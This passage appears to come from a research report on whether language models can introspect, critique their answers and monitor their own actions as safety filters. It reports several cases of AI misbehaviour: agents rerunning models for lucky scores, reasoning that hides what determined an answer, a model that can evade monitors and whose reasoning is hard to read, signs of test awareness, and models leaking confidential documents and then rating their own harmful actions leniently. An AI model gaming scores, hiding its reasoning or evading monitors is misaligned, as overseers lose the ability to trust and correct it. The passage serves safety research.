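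The researchers produced these reports by training a tiny addition to a single layer of the network, and could reproduce them by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. Because such a small change is enough, the reports may have a less impressive explanation. If training pushes a model towards risk in all its output, it may answer "risk" to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" simply because of that general tendency.

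That explanation fits less well with an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained GPT-4o to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to attributes of the options. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. A general push in one direction would hardly reproduce a set of random numbers. Singh and colleagues note, however, that the model might be recalling stored facts about itself rather than observing its decisions as it makes them. A designer could use either kind of self-knowledge, as long as the stored facts stay up to date.

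There is some evidence that models can predict their own behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and the rating fell again after the second round of training. With little effort, an operator could ask for such a rating after every update as a warning sign, but it wouldn't show which rule the filter was missing.

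Most of these questions also hint at a particular fault. Someone who asks "Do you write secure or insecure code?" already suspects the fault and could test for it directly. To list its failure modes, a model has to identify what is wrong with it without such a hint.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an attempt to train that ability. The researchers start with many copies of a model, each with a different known habit. For instance, one copy answers maths questions correctly only when the user gives a password. They then train a single small add-on that makes each copy describe its own habit, and test it on copies not used in the training. Because a model with the add-on may invent habits, the researchers also train the add-on to prefer a true description over descriptions of unrelated habits. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends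 the work to unintended changes in behaviour.

That extension is important because planted habits may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's activations and had helped investigators uncover habits that researchers had trained into a model. None helped to predict how prompt edits would affect behaviour that had arisen naturally. Researchers also know in advance what a planted habit is, so they can check a model's report against it. When a model reports a fault that nobody planted, someone still has to observe the fault in the model's behaviour to find out whether the report is true.

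## Can a model report what happens inside it?

A false statement reads the same whether the model made an honest mistake or meant to deceive someone. A filter that reads only text can't separate the two, so it would help if the model could report what was going on inside it as it wrote. Such a report is hard to check, because a model that claims to be unsure may only be copying how people talk about themselves, and usually nobody knows what the right report would have been.

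### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this by adding a concept of his choice to the model's activations, a method he calls concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he asks a model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "bread", records its activations just before it replies, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The resulting list of numbers roughly represents bread, and adding it to the activations in another conversation pushes the model towards that idea.

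In the test conversation, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and is asked whether it detects one and what it is about. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could start talking about bread, read its own words and conclude that someone had tampered with it, as any outside reader could.

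Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections produced rambling about the concept or garbled text.

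A filter would need a much better record than zero false alarms in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the states worth reporting are rare, even a 1% rate would produce far more mistaken reports than correct ones.

The prompt had also told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may do better.

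Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a real attack in which someone writes part of the model's reply. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and Opus 4.1 afterwards called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model accepted the word as its own choice. It seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations, which could help it spot tampering. But the experiment also shows that someone with access to those activations can alter what the model reports.

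### How the question changes the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then removed it and asked the model about it. The text of that part was fixed, so the model couldn't infer the answer from strange words in it.

With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

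The document didn't help every model. It cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. The Qwen model answered correctly 84% of the time when given meaningless filler text and then a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Injections also changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and under several prompts they changed these answers more than the answers about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that injections generally disturb a model's answers when it is uncertain.

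Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also examined the model with a tool called the logit lens. A language model's final step turns its activations into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, they saw a clear "yes" in the later layers, which was strongest around layer 60 of 64 and faded sharply before the output. So an outside tool could find evidence of the injection when the model answered "no".

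*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation for these denials, based mainly on the open model Gemma3-27B. Some parts of the network, which the researchers call gates, push the answer towards "no" by default. Other parts, called evidence carriers, respond to injections and suppress the gates. A model reports an injection when the suppression is strong enough.

This arrangement comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo, a model whose developers published copies from each training stage, gained the ability from training on pairs of better and worse answers, not from training on good answers alone.

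Safety training also seems to hide some of this ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A small trained addition to the activations raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no meaningful increase in false alarms. An operator could question a modified copy in private to get better reports, while keeping refusals in the model the public uses.

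### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues argue that these models may be detecting that something is unusual, without identifying it as a change to their activations. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from changed activations.

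This result doesn't settle the question for Claude, because outsiders can't inject concepts into Anthropic's models. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept he had injected as the model processed those words, which suggests it has some ability to keep text and injected content separate.

Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection. If researchers add "bread" to a model's activations and then make it name something, "bread" is a likely answer whether or not the model detected the injection. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the evaluators wrote the start of the reply, including the claim to have detected a thought. The injected word was then the most likely next word for 93 of 99 concepts in the model Nemotron and 49 of 101 in Mamba-3. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*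 (2026), two of the largest open models can detect that something has happened but often make up what it was. Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple".

A general alarm for odd internal states might still be useful in a filter, since many jailbreaks are odd too. But a harmless request for a story with an obsessive narrator is also odd, and the filter couldn't distinguish it from a jailbreak using the alarm alone.

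### Judging one's own temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If word *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A word that scores one point higher than another is about seven times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 1.6 times as likely at 2. High temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

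Earlier researchers asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a simple form of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

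The researchers then had each model judge sentences written by the others. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no better than another model's. This counts against introspection because a model with privileged access to its own state should beat an outsider who has the same text. Song and colleagues compare the earlier test to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they were asleep, which would let anyone, including that person, tell whether they had a fever.

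Temperature may be unusually hard to introspect on, because it changes how software picks a word after the network has computed the scores. The network could in principle still detect that it had given the chosen words low scores, which would be harder for another model to infer. These models showed no sign of detecting this.

Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests where a model learns to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model or better, so such a test can't show that the model used information only it could access.

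### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues tried to teach models to explain what happens inside a target model. They ran experiments on the target to get correct explanations, then trained copies of it and other models to give those explanations.

For one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of", but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. This technique, activation patching, shows which parts of a computation affect the answer. For another task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what would happen without it. These are the shares of predictions that were entirely correct:

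| Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen's advantage over Llama is evidence of privileged access, at least for these narrow questions. Qwen's score before training shows that prompting alone didn't elicit the ability.

The researchers also trained models to describe features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to a certain kind of input, such as city names. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100. On the same features, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model, so an operator might get equally good descriptions from the model's predecessor.

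Self-explanation also needs much less training data. Trained on 0.8% of the features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. A developer could run expensive experiments on a small sample, use the results as correct answers to train a copy of the model, and have that copy estimate the rest. But more than a third of the predictions about changed activations were wrong, and Li and colleagues want people to check these explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

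### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it without access to the activations. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, a monitor reading this reasoning found agents admitting that they were rerunning a model in the hope of a lucky score. For most filter designers, written reasoning is the most practical kind of self-report available today.

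However, the reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that a model's explanation of its arithmetic described the method taught in schools, while its circuits, the connected parts that did the calculation, used a different method. This mismatch is harmless if the sum is right, but a filter that relied on such explanations would be checking a process the model hadn't used.

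Researchers can measure the problem with hints, because they can check whether a hint changed the answer. Li and colleagues took the idea from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which found that models sometimes left a hint out of their written reasoning even when it had determined their answer. In Li's test, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in roughly half the cases, but when asked directly, the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. When a model says in its reasoning that it used a hint, that is useful evidence, but a hint may have influenced the answer even if the model doesn't mention it.

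Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the model card a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to the card, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

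OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try. The tests therefore show what Astra can do when instructed more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The evasion results still suggest that a filter could fail to catch a model that is trying to avoid it.

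Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Some researchers criticized the design, mainly because they feared that other companies would copy it and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

### Which representations can become words

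In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tries to identify the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations there would alter the final layer's activations, both at that point in the text and later. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. For activations *h*, the lens gives

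lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's final step for scoring words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the temperature formula with *T* set to 1. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Without *J*, the formula is the logit lens.

A short list of such words accounts for at most 10% of the activations' total variation. To find out whether reports depend on this small part, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another, such as rugby for soccer. They split each concept into the part the lens could express, about 6% or 7% of it, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials,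 compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

A model can also use information without having it ready to report. When Claude continued a story in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when researchers asked when the events took place. Anthropic also reports that when researchers suppressed the reportable part of the computation, Claude could still talk fluently and recall simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. If a fault comes from the rest of the computation, asking the model about it may not reveal the cause.

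For designing filters, the lens is more promising than the model's own reports. In safety tests, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that weren't explicit in Claude's output. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model had apparently recognised a test, and suppressing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed. Unlike a linear probe, the lens doesn't need labelled examples of each kind of harm, so it can suggest faults that nobody thought to label.

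The lens isn't ready to block anything by itself. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an incomplete approximation. Its basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. The word "trick" could also appear in its readings while a model is explaining a card trick. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of tools for studying models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. A designer could use the lens to find suspicious cases, test whether the behaviour is real, and then train a probe or write a rule for it.

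A developer could also give the model its own lens readings and ask it to draft the rules, but a different model could do the same from those readings. The lens requires access to the activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use the lens and has to rely on the model's answers and whatever reasoning the provider shows.

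## Can a model find the faults in its own answers?

A company that sees only a model's text can still give the model one of its own answers and ask what is wrong with it. If the model can identify the faults, it could serve as the judge in a filter, and its criticisms could help in writing the filter's rules. One reason to doubt that it can is that a model able to detect a mistake would presumably not have made it.

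Saunders, Yeh and colleagues reply in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one. Solving a logic puzzle with nine true-or-false variables and a list of conditions may mean searching through 512 combinations, but checking a proposed solution only means comparing it with each condition. A critic can also see the whole answer, while the writer had to commit to each word before producing the next.

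Researchers at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. For example, one critique corrected a summary that had set a story in a medieval kingdom instead of a video game. In deliberately misleading summaries, human reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, although those summaries had fewer obvious faults.

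Saunders and colleagues then compared three abilities on one scale. They measured generation by the average quality of a model's answers. To measure discrimination, they had the model write two answers and keep the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. To measure critique, they had it criticise both answers, asked people how serious each criticism was, and kept the answer with the less serious criticism. Both ways of choosing gave better answers than the average, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all.

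Discrimination worked better than critique on summaries and logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and a reading test. On summaries, the gap was no smaller in larger models. These models could apparently detect some bad summaries without being able to say what was wrong with them, though they may have relied partly on irrelevant cues, such as a careless contributor's writing style. A model that can only discriminate could still judge answers inside a filter, but it would have trouble writing the rule that explains what to block.

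### Answer, critique, revision

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes using self-critique to train a chatbot. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to ask the model how its reply was harmful or illegal, and it answered that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then asked it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against the idea.

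The researchers generated four rounds of critique and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts, picking one of 16 written principles at random for each round. They then trained a model on the revised answers without the critiques, so it would learn to give the better answer straight away. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

A later stage used reinforcement learning. A model read pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices and used its scores as the chatbot's reward. People wrote the principles and judged helpfulness, but nobody labelled answers as harmful.

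Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels. But the critiques contributed surprisingly little. Bai and colleagues found that many were inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without criticising it first. Since the method works without a correct diagnosis of the fault, its success is weak evidence that a model understands its own failures. With too much training, the chatbot also began to include "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in its replies to most hostile prompts, presumably because the scoring model gave the phrase high scores.

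Developers run this loop during training, so it changes the model itself rather than producing a separate filter. Anthropic later used the idea of a constitution to generate training data for classifiers.

### Asking whether an answer is harmful

A simpler use of self-examination does produce a filter. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) gave a model's answer to another copy of the same model and asked whether the text was harmful. If the copy classified the text as harmful, the filter could withhold the answer. The method needs no training.

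Researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could identify harmful answers among their own, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. GPT-3.5 classified 99% of its answers correctly. Llama 2, a small open model, caught nearly all its harmful answers but also flagged 42% of the harmless ones, including one about opening a spreadsheet. When the question about harm came after the answer instead of before it, these false alarms fell to 9%. The researchers suggest that the early question had primed Llama 2 to expect harm.

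Phute and colleagues claim that the filter reduces successful attacks to "virtually 0", but 50 examples are too few to establish that. One miss in 50 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 10%. They also picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 by hand, so the filter faced few borderline cases. They couldn't get a well-known automated attack to work.

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports a harder test that used strings of text designed to confuse a classifier. Self-evaluation still worked where Llama Guard, a model trained for filtering, failed. The researchers acknowledge that self-evaluation can also be attacked, which is to be expected because the evaluating model reads text that an attacker has influenced.

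Anthropic's self-assessment works on the same principle, but the company leaves the blocking to separately trained classifiers.

### When a second look makes things worse

Harmful text is often easy to recognise, but errors in reasoning can be much harder to spot, and models did poorly in early tests of correcting their own. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and try again, with no outside information. They call this intrinsic self-correction. GPT-4's score on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on a common-sense quiz fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

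In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who ate two yogurts a day would spend $75 on them in 30 days. When the researchers told it to find problems with that answer, it said it had made a mistake. The instruction implies that there are problems to find, but more neutral instructions lowered the scores of other models too. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight answers, but all four models did worse on both tests.

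Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%.

Whether revision helps depends on two rates, which *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates: how often a model keeps its right answers and how often it fixes its wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a critic repairs 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. It repairs 6 answers and spoils 8, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. In general, if a share *a* of answers is right at first, and the critic repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones,

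new accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *as*, or equivalently *r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

A critic raises a model's accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, and this gets harder as the model improves. When the model is right 80% of the time, the critic must repair wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the ratio is 19, so a critic that repairs 30% of wrong answers must spoil less than about 1.6% of right ones.

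Repeating the process doesn't make up for a bad critic. In the example, accuracy would fall to 76.8% after another round and continue towards *r*/(*r* + *s*), or 75%. If a model started at 50%, its accuracy would rise towards the same limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a limit of this kind, assuming that both rates stay constant from round to round.

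The condition gives equal weight to a repaired answer and a spoiled one, but the operator of a safety filter usually wouldn't. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) adds a factor λ, the number of repairs needed to make up for one spoiled answer, which changes the condition to (1 − *a*)*r* > λ*as*. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a critic repairs 95% of the harmful answers and spoils 0.1% of the others. Then revision is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.095, meaning that a harmful answer is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a spoiled harmless one. Revision is therefore surely worthwhile if the harmful answers are nerve-agent instructions, but probably not if they are rude jokes.

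### The same error in someone else's words

A model that fails to correct its own error may lack the knowledge to see it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested models on the same errors in two versions. In one, the user's message contained a wrong claim such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the other, Tsui inserted the claim into the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. A model that corrects the claim only when it comes from the user has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own reply.

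Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's "blind spot" is the relative drop in how often it recovers from an error when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. None of these were reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

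The cause seems fairly shallow. Ordinary training data consists mostly of polished answers, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 5,300 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models, whose training data is full of corrections, had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the inserted errors with extended reasoning off and 89.4% with it on.

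A filter can avoid this blind spot by presenting the answer to a fresh copy as someone else's text, as Phute and colleagues did in 2023. But the 64.5% comes from errors that the researcher planted. When Tsui used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when they were presented as the user's. The models missed the rest whether the errors were presented as their own or the user's, in many cases perhaps because they didn't know the right answer. A fresh copy would have the same gaps in knowledge, which supports the argument from shared blind spots.

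### Do the early findings still hold?

Zhang tested 29 open models, some of them trained for reasoning, on reading comprehension, school mathematics and questions about cause and effect. Always accepting a model's revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading test, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. On the reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by about one percentage point, because 89% of its first answers were right.

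Some gains were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17% to 43% in mathematics, though it also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Part of an improvement like this may not come from better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that in small and mid-sized models, nearly all the change after self-correction can come from formatting, because the scoring software could read only one of the two answers, the original or the revision.

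Reasoning models gave mixed results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong mathematics answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, while its score on cause-and-effect questions rose by 7.3 points. Zhang had limited the length of its reasoning in the mathematics test, which cut off about half of its first attempts, so the mathematics result isn't a fair measure of what the model can do.

The type of task seems to matter more than the age of the model. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly before and after self-correction:

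| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic puzzles | 97.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 34.2 | 35.4 |

Solutions to the logic puzzles are easy to check, like those to the puzzle with nine variables, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong on them. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues had other models rate how easy each type of reasoning question was to check, and self-correction helped more on the types rated easier. Gemini's small gain on the exam could easily be due to chance.

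A model that changes nearly every answer also does little to identify the faulty ones. In a word-association game, Haiku replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored slightly worse.

So the title of the 2023 paper is too sweeping for current models, which do correct some of their reasoning without help. The warning still applies where a model has no good way to check its answer. Reasoning models also make many corrections before they give a first answer, which probably leaves fewer errors to find afterward. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. It suggests that a strong model already avoids shallow mistakes, so the ones it still makes are deeper and harder to fix. If so, the faults that remain in a very capable model are the ones it is least likely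 to catch by critiquing itself.

Training can help models find and correct some of their own errors. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trained model that scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt at a set of mathematics problems than on its first. On the second attempt it changed 1.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, down from 15.8% before the training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), researchers trained models to judge whether solutions were correct. The models got much better at catching errors in their own solutions and in other models', so the skill was partly general.

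Making errors easier to locate also helps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its reasoning as separate steps, identifies the step where it went wrong and tries again from there. With a perfect checker to determine whether the answer was right, this improved results by 20% to 40% over ordinary written reasoning. The method still produced a net gain when the model checked its own answers.

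### Faults that a test can settle

Checkers like that exist for some kinds of work. Software can run a model's program against tests and return the error messages, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback because it gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the answer. A test catches only the mistakes it covers, but it catches them however confident the model was.

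Whether an answer is harmful or deceptive is mostly a matter of judgement. A program can't test whether a paragraph is dangerous by running it, and nobody should check instructions for a nerve agent by following them. To call a statement deceptive, a judge needs some idea of what the model had reason to believe. HaloGuard found that even the labels are open to dispute.

Most of the faults a safety filter has to catch are matters of judgement, but a filter for agents also has to catch some that software can test for. Software can check whether a coding agent ran its tests, whether a purchase exceeds the budget, or whether a script contacted an outside computer. The designer should use ordinary code for these checks instead of a model's opinion.

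Models may still judge harm well without an outside test. Huang and colleagues concede that a model may recognise an inappropriate answer even if it can't find errors in its own reasoning. Recognising a recipe for explosives doesn't require redoing a long calculation, which may be why the simple filter from 2023 did so well on blatant examples. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models were better at identifying harm.

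Subtle cases are harder. A copy of the model may share the mistaken belief behind a bad answer, and no error message will correct it. A model may also judge its own actions more leniently than other people's. Saunders and colleagues point out that on questions where people disagree, it may be impossible to write an answer that nobody could criticise.

Written rules can make part of a judgement easier to check. "Does this answer give quantities for a listed chemical?" is easier to check than "Is this answer harmful?" The results on checkable tasks suggest that a model would review its own work more reliably against narrow rules like this, but Stav and colleagues didn't test questions of harm. The rules would also have to name the right chemicals.

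## Can a model police its own actions?

An agent may delete a database before anyone reads about it, whereas a person can ignore a bad answer. Developers therefore want to check actions before they take effect, and the easiest checker to use is the model that proposed them. A developer can ask a coding agent whether the patch (a set of changes to a program) it has written is ready to merge. An agent that handles email can rate the risk of each tool call (a command it sends to a tool) and go ahead only if the rating is low. This is called self-monitoring, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to answer one more question.

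Asking a person to approve each action works badly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who get too many of them stop paying close attention.

### The same action in a different place

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own, which is called self-attribution bias. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation, as if someone else had produced it. In the "previous turn" version, the action was in the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version,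 the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on four datasets. In the first, models rated the correctness of their own patches for real software bugs from SWE-bench. The second used the same software, but with added comments instructing the model to write insecure code. The other two covered computer use, with scenarios such as phishing emails and a simulated company where an agent could leak confidential documents.

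SWE-bench gives the clearest result because software tests determine whether each patch works. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, using a score called AUROC. Take one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(*r*_pass > *r*_fail) + ½ P(*r*_pass = *r*_fail).

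Suppose two passing patches get ratings of 9 and 6, and two failing ones get 7 and 3. The passing patch has the higher rating in three of the four pairs of one passing and one failing patch, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. From the first case to the last, the share of pairs of one broken and one working patch that were ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 100 to 11 in 100. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, so no threshold could separate them as well as before. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have corrected for the leniency by raising the threshold.

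In the dataset with planted comments, the researchers kept only patches in which the model had followed the bad instruction, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

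Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. Its average ratings usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt named it, another model, or no one as the author. The bias appeared when the patch was in one of the model's own turns. Extended reasoning mostly removed the similar blind spot that Tsui found with planted errors, but letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer about insecure code had no consistent effect on its self-attribution bias.

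The bias isn't universal. On a set of fixed essays about ethical questions, seven of the ten models were harsher on an essay when the conversation presented it as their own. The coding and email tasks were short and simple, so it is unknown how large the effect would be in an agent session lasting hours. Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes the bias, but they suspect that a model somehow recognises its own work.

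### Why stored examples give too good a score

A developer usually tests a monitor on a stored set of labelled actions, most of them written by people or other models. Even if she puts each action in the model's previous turn to match the real system's format, the monitor may look better than it is because the model didn't produce those actions.

On SWE-bench, the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-monitoring formats when the patches came from another model. This comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 rated its own patches while Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, so the two conditions used different monitors. But the researchers also had the models rate one another's patches, and ratings were inflated mostly when a model rated its own.

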